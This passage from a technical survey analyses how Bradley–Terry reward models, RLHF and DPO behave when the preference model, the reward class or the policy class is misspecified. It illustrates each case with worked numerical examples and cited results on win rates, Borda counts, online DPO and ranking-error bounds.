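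The fitted gap between A and B is 1.42 when they are the only two responses and 1.215 when C is included, even though people's opinions of A and B are the same in both cases. The gap also depends on how common C is. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a reference policy that gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the gap falls to 0.85. A correctly specified model would return the same gap in all three cases.

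Other wrong links distort the gaps differently. If people follow the normal link, a true lead of 1 corresponds to log-odds of 1.67 and a lead of 2 to log-odds of 3.76, more than twice as much, so large gaps look too large relative to small ones. These mismatches make it possible to estimate the link from data on three or more responses instead of assuming it.

### What survives: ranking by win rate

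The fitted rewards are in the right order in all these examples, for a reason that also explains what happens when there is no true reward.

Fix a prompt, number the responses, and write p*(i, j) for the probability that people prefer response i to response j, with p*(i, i) = 1/2. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from π_ref. The pair then has weight π_ref(i)π_ref(j), and the expected loss is

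L(r) = −Σ_i Σ_j π_ref(i) π_ref(j) p*(i, j) log σ(r_i − r_j)

The score r_i appears in the terms where i wins and in those where it loses. Differentiating with respect to r_i and collecting both kinds of term gives

∂L/∂r_i = π_ref(i) Σ_j π_ref(j) [σ(r_i − r_j) − p*(i, j)]

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the fitted reward r̄ satisfies, for every response i that π_ref can produce,

Σ_j π_ref(j) σ(r̄_i − r̄_j) = Σ_j π_ref(j) p*(i, j)

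The left-hand side is the fitted model's predicted win rate for response i against a random response from π_ref, and the right-hand side is the true win rate. The fitted model therefore matches each response's overall win rate exactly, even though it may be wrong about every individual pair.

The ranking follows from this equation. Let f(t) = Σ_j π_ref(j) σ(t − r̄_j), the predicted win rate against π_ref of a response with score t. The equation implies that the true win rate of response i is f(r̄_i). Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so a response has a higher fitted reward if and only if it has a higher true win rate against π_ref. The argument requires a finite minimum, which exists if every p*(i, j) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

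*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the win-rate equation to Zermelo's work on the same model. Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it, all assuming that the model was correct. The equation can be used here because its derivation doesn't rely on that assumption. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO with an unrestricted policy produces the same ordering by win rate. DPO orders responses by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so the response with the highest win rate gains the most probability relative to the reference policy, but it may still not be the most likely response.

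If the preference model is wrong only in its link function, the fitted reward still ranks responses exactly as r* does. If p*(i, j) = F(r*_i − r*_j) for some increasing F, a response with a higher true reward is more likely to win against any given opponent, so it has a higher win rate and gets a higher fitted reward. The policy's regret therefore goes to zero as β goes to zero. At a fixed β, the policy doesn't converge to the regularised optimum, however much data the developer collects, because the fitted reward distorts the gaps in reward between responses.

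The argument holds without a link, provided that a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, and strictly better against at least one that π_ref can produce. It also requires independent draws from π_ref. Suppose the annotators who press the wrong button 10% of the time compare only A with B, B with C, and C with a fourth response D, whose true reward is 6. These comparisons form no loops, so the fit reproduces every recorded win rate. It places A above C by two steps of 1.42, or 2.83 in all, and D above C by 2.18. A therefore ranks first even though D's true reward is higher by 2, and an unpenalised policy loses 2 units of true reward on every answer. The choice of pairs alone produces this wrong ranking, since every majority is correct and the link is increasing.

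### Preferences with no reward behind them

Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. As we saw earlier, no reward can reproduce such a cycle. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, prove this for the Bradley–Terry model by adding up the reward differences around the cycle. The differences would have to be equal because the win rates are equal, and they must also add up to zero. Each difference is therefore zero, which gives win rates of 50%, not 80%.

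The loss still has a minimum. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the three fitted rewards are equal. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although people have clear preferences in all three. Because the rewards are equal, the policy stays at π_ref.

When the reference probabilities are unequal, the tie breaks and the winner depends on those probabilities. Here, comparing a response with itself counts as half a win in each win rate.

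| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 53% | 41% | 56% | C |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 56% | 53% | 41% | A |

In the second row, C comes first because it beats A, the most common opponent. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, −0.49 for B and 0.12 for C. At β = 0.5 the policy gives A 58% of the time, B 13% and C 29%, so A remains the most likely response. As β goes to zero, the policy gives only C, even though people prefer B to C 80% of the time.

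If the developer then collected fresh comparisons from this policy, most would be against C, so B would have the highest win rate. A policy trained on those comparisons would favour B, and the policy from the next round would favour A. Even with unlimited data and exact optimisation in every round, the policy would keep cycling through C, B and A.

Real preferences are unlikely to be so lopsided. Xing finds that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, have a cyclic component that exceeds sampling noise but is small.

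### Redefining the optimum

Higuchi and Suzuki conclude that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model lose statistical consistency when preferences deviate from it. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim. Higuchi and Suzuki's proof shows that the fitted probabilities cannot converge to p*, but the policy can still converge to the best one as β goes to zero if the link function is wrong, as the previous derivation shows. If the preferences contain a cycle, there is no true reward, so the regularised optimum and regret are undefined, and the policy's convergence can only be judged against some other target.

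One candidate target is total preference, the probability that people prefer a response from the policy to one from π_ref. This is the average win rate of the policy's responses. The policy that maximises it always gives the response with the highest win rate, which also has the highest fitted reward. Bradley–Terry training is therefore consistent for this target as β goes to zero, whatever people's preferences are, provided that the reward class is unrestricted and the pairs are independent draws from π_ref. In the second row of the table, always giving C achieves a total preference of 56%. The weakness of this target is that it compares a policy only with π_ref, so changing π_ref can change which response is optimal for the same people.

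Another candidate is a policy that no other policy beats, which doesn't depend on the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a game in which two policies each produce a response and people pick the one they prefer. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that wins at least half the time against every other distribution. One always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In the cycle it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, whatever π_ref is, because with unequal shares a response that beats the most likely one would win more than half the time. If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the maximal lottery by having it play against its own earlier versions, without fitting a reward first.

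Higuchi and Suzuki instead target the distribution of responses that annotators mark as preferred. This distribution exists however people choose, so an estimator can be consistent for it without a preference model. But a policy that matches this distribution can still give worse responses. In the two-response example with a gap of 2 and no button errors, the better response wins 88.1% of comparisons, so the policy gives the worse response 11.9% of the time, even when the developer has enough data to be certain which is better.

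### Annotators who want different things

The earlier example of three equal groups showed that pooling annotators who disagree can produce a cycle even if each of them is consistent. The dataset usually doesn't record who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context can also include the instructions an annotator received, which differ, for example, when developers pool comparisons that reward helpfulness with comparisons that reward harmlessness.

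Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count. In voting, a candidate's Borda count is the number of times a voter ranks a rival below it, added up over all voters and rivals. With responses as candidates, the count is proportional to the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This probability is the win rate from the previous derivation, with every alternative equally likely.

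The proof assumes an unrestricted reward and unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs. It also adds a small penalty on the squared rewards, so that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards even if everyone prefers one response to another. The penalty leaves the ranking unchanged because its derivative increases with the reward, as the predicted win rate does.

The Borda count can differ sharply from the average reward across annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The customers say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers would rather see something else and gain 1 unit of reward when the information is left out, while the other 20% need it and gain 10 units when it is included.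 Including it would raise the average reward by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the labels record only which response each customer prefers, not how much it matters to them. A response that includes the information wins only 20% of its comparisons and gets a lower fitted reward, so the policy learns to leave the information out.

No other analysis of the same labels can recover the average reward. Consider two populations that choose between A and B according to the Bradley–Terry model. In the first, everyone values A more by 0.41. In the second, 65% value A more by 2.5 and 35% value B more by 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons in both populations, but the average reward favours A by 0.41 in the first and B by about 1.9 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous preference model, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons when there are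 at least two responses and two types of annotator. Learning the ranking requires some information about who made which choice.

Disagreement among annotators also removes the protection against a wrong link function that a shared reward provided. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
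| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward, but with uniform sampling and a logistic link, DPO ranks response 1 above it. If annotators' choices follow a flatter curve, σ(t/2) instead of σ(t), DPO ranks response 2 above response 1, even though the average rewards haven't changed. The link matters because it determines how much a strong preference counts compared with a weak one when the choices of the two types of annotators are pooled.

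The order is also sensitive to sampling. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 ahead of response 2, even though response 3 has the lowest average reward. The population is almost evenly split between responses 1 and 2, so their order depends on how each compares with response 3. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count has a related weakness, sensitivity to clones. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem arises naturally with language models, because sampling produces many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase adds another opponent of the same kind, which can change the ranking of unrelated answers.

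When annotators disagree strongly, the Borda count tends to favour compromises. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of annotators strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward (1, against 1.33 for either extreme) but the highest win rate, although they beat each alternative only 50.3% of the time. As β falls, the policy gives increasing weight to even a small lead. Whether a compromise is a bad outcome depends on what the developer wants. A response that few people strongly dislike may be preferable to one that delights half the population and annoys the rest, and the average reward does not measure that difference.

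Shirali and colleagues looked for similar reversals in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers treated the answer options as responses and inferred a reward for each political group from how often its members chose each option. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, but "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Modestly changing how often each option appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. Real opinion data can therefore produce the effect, but the rewards come from an assumed choice model, and the participants never compared responses from a language model.

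Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues on how much average reward the Borda count can lose. It assumes that annotators have rewards between 0 and 1 and choose according to σ(η × reward difference), so a larger η means more decisive annotators. When η is large, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to that of the unpenalised Bradley–Terry policy is at least about η and at most of the order of η². No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, which the maximal lottery attains. Decisive annotators make the problem worse because they choose almost the same way whether their preference is mild or strong.

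Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling preferences also gives annotators a reason to lie. An annotator who likes A best and B almost as much can help A by voting against B in every comparison, even when the other response is plainly worse. This lowers B's win rate and therefore its fitted reward. The reward then reflects strategy as well as preference, and collecting more comparisons from the same annotators does not separate the two.

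Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues note that training then aims at the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by a majority. Keeping only the majority choice discards the difference between a 51% and a 99% majority, and it would not help the students in the Pell Grant example, who lose the majority vote too.

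### Limited attention

A single annotator with a perfectly coherent reward can also violate the Bradley–Terry model, if some differences are harder to notice than others. A factual error buried in a long answer may matter a great deal and still go unseen, whereas a broken sentence is obvious. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of preferring response i to response j as

d_ij + a_ij (R_i − R_j)

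R is the reward that the annotator would assign after careful thought, and a_ij ≥ 0 measures how much attention the annotator gives the comparison. The default d_ij covers influences unrelated to R, such as the order in which the responses appear. Xing motivates the formula with a theory of people who ration their attention, but does not fully derive it from that theory.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log-odds are a constant multiple of the difference in R, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly and the constant acts like a change in β. Defaults can distort the fitted reward without worsening the fit. Suppose annotators add a fixed bonus of 1.5 to the log-odds of a longer answer over a shorter one, and for some question the shorter answer's R is higher by 1. With full attention (a = 1), the fitted reward is 0.5 higher for the longer answer. If every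 response has its own fixed bonus, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, so the preference model is correct and no test of the Bradley–Terry form detects that the recovered reward is wrong.

Attention that varies from pair to pair can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Annotators easily see that B is better than C but find it hard to tell A from either. One of Xing's settings gives the following win rates.

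| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

With equal sampling, A wins 60% of its comparisons with other responses. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. B therefore has the higher win rate and the higher fitted reward, 1.11 compared with 0.98 for A when C's reward is set to 0. An unpenalised policy converges to always giving B and has a regret of 1. No increasing link could produce these win rates, because A usually beats B and so would have to beat C more often than B does, but A beats C only 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time.

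The maximal lottery selects A here because a majority prefers A to each alternative. Training on majority labels would also select A, but the gaps between fitted rewards would grow without limit unless the loss penalised large rewards. Both remedies rely on the majorities being right. If annotators overlook A's advantage entirely and a default favours B, most of them will choose B, and no rule that uses only their choices can put A first.

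Xing proves that a richer model of attention does not solve the problem either. If defaults can take any value, every set of rewards is compatible with the observed choices. If there are no defaults but attention can vary freely, every set of rewards that agrees with the majorities is compatible with the choices. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit the table above, but so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if annotators give less attention to the comparisons that involve A. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good or that annotators cannot tell which is better, and repeating the comparison will never distinguish between these two explanations.

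Even when the degree of attention, a, is known, lower attention means more comparisons are needed. The information in a choice about the size of a reward difference is proportional to a². Xing shows that identifying the better of two responses whose rewards differ by δ takes on the order of 1/(a²δ²) comparisons, so halving attention quadruples the number required.

Measurements other than the choice can supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, with the true difference known on every trial. The steepness of the curve relating this difference to people's choices varied sixfold between participants, so the same difference produced very different win rates. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while decision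 time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is far simpler than judging answers, though, and a slow decision about a long answer may reflect little more than reading time.

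## What the policy converges to when the reward model cannot express the true reward

Suppose now that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but no setting of θ reproduces the true reward. Training still finds the reward function in the class with the closest fit in average KL divergence. When the preference model was wrong, the learned reward still ranked responses by win rate because the reward model could give each response any score. With a restricted reward class, that ranking can be wrong, and the limiting policy may converge to the worst available response. The response it converges to can depend on which pairs annotators compare.

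### A reward model that sees only length

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reward model uses only their length, computing r_θ = θ × length.

| Response | Length | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 2 | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks the long response first when θ is positive and the short one first when θ is negative. No value of θ makes it rank the medium response first, although people like that one best.

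By the Bradley–Terry formula, medium beats short 73.1% of the time, long beats medium 31.0% of the time, and long beats short 55.0% of the time. Let a, b and c be the shares of these three pairs in the data. The derivative of the expected loss is zero when

a [σ(θ) − 0.731] + b [σ(θ) − 0.310] + 2c [σ(2θ) − 0.550] = 0

Each bracket is the error in one predicted win rate. The last term has a factor of 2 because the long and short responses differ in length by 2.

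If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the solution is θ̄ ≈ 0.094, and the fitted rewards are 0, 0.094 and 0.188. As β goes to zero, the policy gives only the long response and has a regret of 0.8, even with unlimited data. A reference policy that gives each response equally often earns an average reward of 0.4, so training halves the average reward.

Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but the reference policy gives the short response 1/7 of the time and the medium and long responses 3/7 of the time each. The developer draws both responses in each pair independently from this policy, so comparisons of medium with long become three times as common as each of the other two comparisons. The solution is now θ̄ ≈ −0.12, so the policy converges to the short response as β goes to zero, with a regret of 1.

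The equation makes the fitted model predict the correct average difference in length between winners and losers, and θ̄ always has the same sign as that difference. Winners are on average 0.094 longer than losers with equal sampling, but 0.096 shorter with the second reference policy. The longer response usually wins when one of the two is short, but the shorter one usually wins when annotators compare medium with long, so θ̄ becomes negative once comparisons of medium with long make up more than about 47% of the data.

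The length-only model has one parameter, so it satisfies only this equation, while an unrestricted model satisfies one for each response. A reward that is linear in several features likewise matches the average difference between winners and losers in each feature, but it need not match any response's win rate. If the class contained the true reward, every bracket would be zero at θ*, and the shares a, b and c would not matter.

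With the second reference policy, training also does not find the best reward in the class. Any positive θ would lead to the long response and a regret of 0.8, but minimizing the logistic loss gives a negative θ.

A larger β reduces the error. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5, the learned policy gives the medium response 33% of the time and the long one 40%, whereas the regularised optimum gives the medium one 75% of the time. Adding the square of the length as a second feature removes the error, because 1.9 × length − 0.9 × length² equals the true reward for all three responses.

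### DPO's implied reward class

DPO has no separate reward model, so it makes the assumption about the policy instead, requiring the true reward to be one of the implied rewards β log(π_θ/π_ref) that its policies can form. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that when this assumption fails, DPO finds the closest fit among these implied rewards, in the same sense as a reward model does.

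Suppose the policy in the length example must have the form π_ref × exp(θ × length), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its implied reward is βθ × length plus a constant, which is the length-only reward again. DPO converges to the same policies as before, with regrets of 0.8 and 1 as β goes to zero.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO moves away from the best response even though the policy class can favour it. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so a negative θ favours B, the best response. However, A usually beats C, so comparisons between them push θ up, which raises A's probability and lowers B's. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C and β = 1, the limiting policy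 gives A 67% of the time and B 9%. Its average reward is 0.85, compared with 1 for the reference policy.

This failure occurs even though the reference policy covers every response. It gives each one a third of the time, so no policy can more than triple a response's probability. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this kind of coverage is not enough for DPO to find the best policy. Their example does need an unbalanced dataset, however. If responses were drawn independently from the reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common, and DPO would favour B. The direction reverses only if comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as those of each of the other two pairs. The length example needs no such imbalance.

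Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way, whatever the policy class. The reference policy is in the class and has zero KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well after the penalty is subtracted must have at least as high an average reward.

DPO's reward class also depends on β. Suppose training can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 4. The implied reward gap between them is then at most 4β, or 0.4 at β = 0.1. Lowering β should bring the policy closer to the highest true reward, but it can also shrink the class so that it no longer contains the true reward.

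Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, for language models, DPO's assumption is harder to satisfy than the corresponding assumption about a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives each token has to reflect how well the possible continuations will turn out. In the regularised optimum, the weight on a token depends on the average of exp(r*/β) over all the ways π_ref might complete the response.

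For example, suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0, and β = 0.5. After the first word "A", π_ref reaches a correct answer 90% of the time, and after "B" only 10% of the time. The average of exp(r*/β) is 6.75 after "A" and 1.64 after "B", so the regularised optimum multiplies the odds of starting with "A" rather than "B" by 4.1. A reward model only has to recognise a correct answer, but the policy also has to represent how likely π_ref is to reach one from each beginning. Those probabilities would change if π_ref changed, even if the true reward stayed the same.

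This harder target can also require more data when both classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n samples, the squared error of the fitted reward differences falls like k log d/n if the reward estimator is limited to k features. No estimator for the DPO model can do better than order d/n once n is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. The smaller error requires an estimator that is hard to compute in general. For a more practical estimator, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, they prove an error bound of order √(k log d/n). This bound is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies.

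### When two-stage RLHF beats DPO and when it loses

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under all four combinations of a right or wrong reward class and a right or wrong policy class. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited pairs drawn from π_ref and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by true reward minus the KL penalty. Each entry below is the regret in the length example as β goes to zero, with equal reference probabilities.

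| | Unrestricted policy | Length-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reward | RLHF 0, DPO 0 | RLHF 0.59, DPO 0.80 |
| Length-only reward | RLHF 0.80, DPO 0 | RLHF 0.80, DPO 0.80 |

If both classes contain the truth, both methods reach the regularised optimum (Proposition 1), for the reasons given in the four-step proof.

If the policy class is wrong but the reward model is right, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better (Proposition 3). This is because the first stage recovers the true reward and the second finds the best policy for it in the same class DPO uses. In the length example, RLHF converges to a mixture of 23% short, 32% medium and 45% long, with an average reward of 0.41. DPO fits its implied reward to win rates without accounting for how much reward the resulting policy earns, and as β goes to zero it puts all the probability on the long response.

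Shi and colleagues prove that the gap can be strict, using a case that also fits the length example. Suppose people like the short and long responses equally and the medium one less. The medium response's losses to the long one push θ up as much as its losses to the short one push θ down. DPO therefore keeps θ at zero for every β and gives the worst response a third of the time. When β is small, RLHF moves almost all the probability to one of the two good responses.

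If the reward class cannot express the true reward but the policy class contains the regularised optimum, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better (Proposition 5), because DPO finds that optimum while RLHF optimises the wrong reward. In the case with two equally good responses, a reward model that depends only on length learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF never leaves the reference policy. A narrow reward class is plausible in practice because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI used for its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

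When both classes are wrong, RLHF and DPO end with the same policy if the reward class equals DPO's implied class (Proposition 6). Both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they learn the same reward, and DPO's policy is already the best one for that reward. If instead either class strictly contains the other, either method can produce the better policy (Propositions 8 and 9).

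The constructions behind Propositions 8 and 9 show only that each outcome is possible. In one, the reward class contains a single function, so the reward model learns nothing from the data. That function happens to lead to a policy worth 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO's. In another, DPO wins by about 0.000005. The theory therefore doesn't predict which method will win when both classes are wrong. When only one class is wrong, it does predict a winner, and experiments on small language models, also by Shi and colleagues, agree with that prediction.

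Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) earlier compared RLHF and DPO in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, for linear rewards and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the same kind of features. According to the summary by Shi and colleagues, they measure true reward without the KL penalty, so both methods keep some regret at a fixed β. Statistical error adds a term of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is 100 comparisons per feature at β = 0.1.

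When the true reward lies outside the class, Nika and colleagues add a different term for each method. For RLHF, this is the distance between the true reward and the best reward the method can express. For DPO, it is the distance between the ideal regularised policy and the best one the method can express. Neither term shrinks with more comparisons. As in the four cases, the choice between the methods depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to represent.

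### What online DPO can repair

Online DPO collects new comparisons during training, using pairs of responses from the current policy. These new comparisons change the policy that training converges to whenever the model is misspecified.

In the length example with a length-only policy, ordinary DPO moves towards the long response and collects no new comparisons from the updated policy. Online DPO samples comparisons from the current policy, so the same move makes it compare the medium and long responses more often. The medium response wins most of these comparisons, which lowers θ again. As β goes to zero, online DPO converges to almost exactly the same mixture as RLHF with a perfect reward model, and its regret is 0.59 instead of 0.80. It still cannot favour the medium response, because no policy in the class does.

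Online DPO can improve on both RLHF and ordinary DPO even when those two share the same wrong class (Proposition 7). Shi and colleagues prove this with a case in which the long response has a reward of 24, the short one 12 and the medium one 0. With β = 1 and a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF and ordinary DPO both give the long response about 59% of the time. Online DPO moves the policy as far as the class allows and gives the long response 87% of the time.

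Drawing fresh pairs from the current policy helps because it brings DPO's gradient closer to the true objective's. On such pairs, the true objective's gradient weights each pair by the true reward gap minus the implied one, while DPO's gradient weights it by the true win rate minus the implied one. When the gaps are small, the logistic curve that converts them to win rates is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. For larger gaps, Shi and colleagues analyse PILAF, a sampling scheme that shows annotators more pairs from the flatter parts of the curve. They prove that online DPO then approximately follows the true objective, though the error can be large when rewards are large or the current fit is poor.

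Online DPO cannot always match RLHF when only the policy class is wrong (Proposition 4). Shi and colleagues reuse the example with two equally good responses, giving each good response a reward of 12 and the medium response a reward of 0, with β = 1. Online DPO with PILAF stays at the reference policy, whose value is 8. Moving as far as the class allows towards either good response would raise the value to about 9.9, even after the KL penalty.

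Online DPO misses this improvement because win rates cannot exceed 100%. Annotators almost always pick the better response whether its lead is 5 or 12, so their choices do not show how much reward a move would gain. The failure also depends on β. In this example, if β is below about two thirds, the reference policy is no longer stable, and a small move towards either good response grows.

### Whether a lower loss means fewer ranking errors

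"Consistency" also has a meaning in learning theory that does not involve the number of comparisons. A reward model's ranking error is the share of comparisons in which the response it scores lower wins. This error is hard to minimise directly, so developers minimise the logistic loss instead. The logistic loss is consistent if an expected loss close to the minimum guarantees a ranking error close to the minimum. A method can be consistent in this sense and still converge to the wrong reward as the number of comparisons grows.

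The expected loss works as a substitute for ranking error if the reward class contains the true reward. In that case, if the expected loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities is δ. A model ranks a pair wrongly only if its predicted probability is on the opposite side of 50% from the true one. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by KL divergence, then implies that the ranking error is at most √(2δ) above its minimum. For example, if the excess loss is 0.005, the excess ranking error is at most 0.1.

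A restricted class has no such guarantee. In the length example, suppose that comparisons of medium with long are 1.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. Minimizing the logistic loss then gives a positive θ, which ranks 50.6% of comparisons wrongly, although any negative θ would rank only 49.4% wrongly. This happens because the logistic loss gives extra weight to pairs with a large difference in length, while the ranking error counts every comparison equally.

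In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study this question for a restricted class H, under the name H-consistency. An H-consistency bound limits the excess ranking error in terms of the excess loss, both measured relative to the best in H. It includes correction terms for when H can do its best on each pair separately but not on all pairs at once. They prove that for a broad range of classes, including typical neural networks, any such bound that holds for every distribution of comparisons allows a ranking error of 100%, however small the excess loss.

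The proof uses two responses so similar that every model in the class scores them within ε of each other. People always prefer the second. A model that gives both a score of zero gets every comparison wrong, because the proof treats a tie as a preference for the first. But its loss is close to the lowest that any model in the class can achieve. If ε = 0.01, the best model's loss is only 0.005 lower under the standard logistic loss.

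This does not contradict the √(2δ) bound. If people always prefer one response, the true reward gap is infinite under the Bradley–Terry model, so a class limited to gaps of 0.01 is badly misspecified. The model that scores both responses zero is close to the best in the class but far from the true reward. If the true reward belonged to the class, near-identical responses would have nearly equal rewards and people would choose between them almost evenly, so ranking them wrongly would add little error. Even in the constructed case, the model that exactly minimises the loss ranks the pair correctly, so the result concerns models that come close to the minimum without reaching it.

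Mohri and Zhong show that a margin restores the guarantee. If every model in the class separates every pair of responses by at least γ, and some models achieve exactly that separation in each direction, the excess ranking error under DPO's loss is at most the excess loss divided by βγ, apart from the correction terms. They acknowledge that an ordinary neural network cannot meet this condition if its preference between two responses changes as the prompt varies continuously, because its score difference would have to pass through zero.

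Putting the margin in the loss penalises a model unless the winner leads by more than γ. This adds a term to the bound that does not shrink as training improves. With γ = 1 and a pair on which people split 73% to 27%, the term is 0.52 even for an unrestricted reward model. The excess ranking error for such a pair can be at most 0.46, so the bound guarantees nothing for it. The margin also changes the fitted reward. The true gap for this pair is 1, but minimising the shifted loss gives 1.65, so a method designed to improve ranking no longer has the convergence to the true reward that the ordinary loss provides.

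A fixed margin also forces the model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong propose a structure-aware version of DPO, in which the margin grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. They report that it outperforms DPO on two public preference datasets, with a 58.5% win rate in head-to-head comparisons of response quality.

A low ranking error does not ensure a good policy either. With the second reference policy in the length example, training selects a negative θ, which has the lowest ranking error in the class (44%, against 56% for any positive θ). Yet as β goes to zero, the policy converges to giving only the short response, which has the lowest true reward of the three. This can happen because ranking error is an average over the comparisons in the data, while an unpenalised policy depends only on which response the reward model ranks first.

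## Which guarantees are lost and which remain

When either model is wrong, the estimate still converges to θ̄ at a rate of 1/√n, but the guarantees about the true reward fail because θ̄ no longer reproduces that reward. The 2ε bound on regularised regret still holds because its proof does not depend on how the developer obtained the learned reward. In Shi and colleagues' version, the regularised regret is at most the largest error in any reward difference, provided the policy class contains the optimum for the learned reward.

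In the length example with equal sampling, that largest error is 0.91, because the medium response's true reward is 1 higher than the short one's, while its fitted reward is only 0.09 higher. The regret as β goes to zero is 0.8, so the bound is informative, but a developer would have to know the true reward to compute it.

### A floor under the regret

Ye and colleagues separate the regret that more data can remove from the regret that it cannot. Let J(θ) be the expected true reward of the policy that the parameters θ lead to, and let R(θ) be its shortfall from the best policy. Their Theorem 6.3 says that

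E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ̄) + ½ trace(Var(θ̂) × (−∇²J(θ̄))) + a remainder of order n^(−3/2)

(The published theorem omits the ½, which appears in its proof.) The first term is a floor that does not depend on n. The second is the reward lost to estimation error, which depends on how widely θ̂ scatters around θ̄ and on the curvature of J. It shrinks like 1/n, and the remainder shrinks faster. More comparisons of the same kind therefore reduce only the last two terms. To lower the floor, a developer has to change something else, such as the link function, the reward class, β or the choice of pairs.

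The theorem comes from a Taylor expansion of J around θ̄, which also has a first-order term, −∇J(θ̄)·(θ̂ − θ̄). Ye and colleagues remove this term by assuming that θ̄ maximises J. Their supplement states the condition with "minimizer", but the proof uses "maximizer". Since θ̄ minimises the logistic loss, training gives no reason to expect that it also maximises J. Shi and colleagues express the final policy's value as a function of the reward model's parameters and note that maximising it differs from maximising the likelihood. The length example with the second reference policy illustrated this difference.

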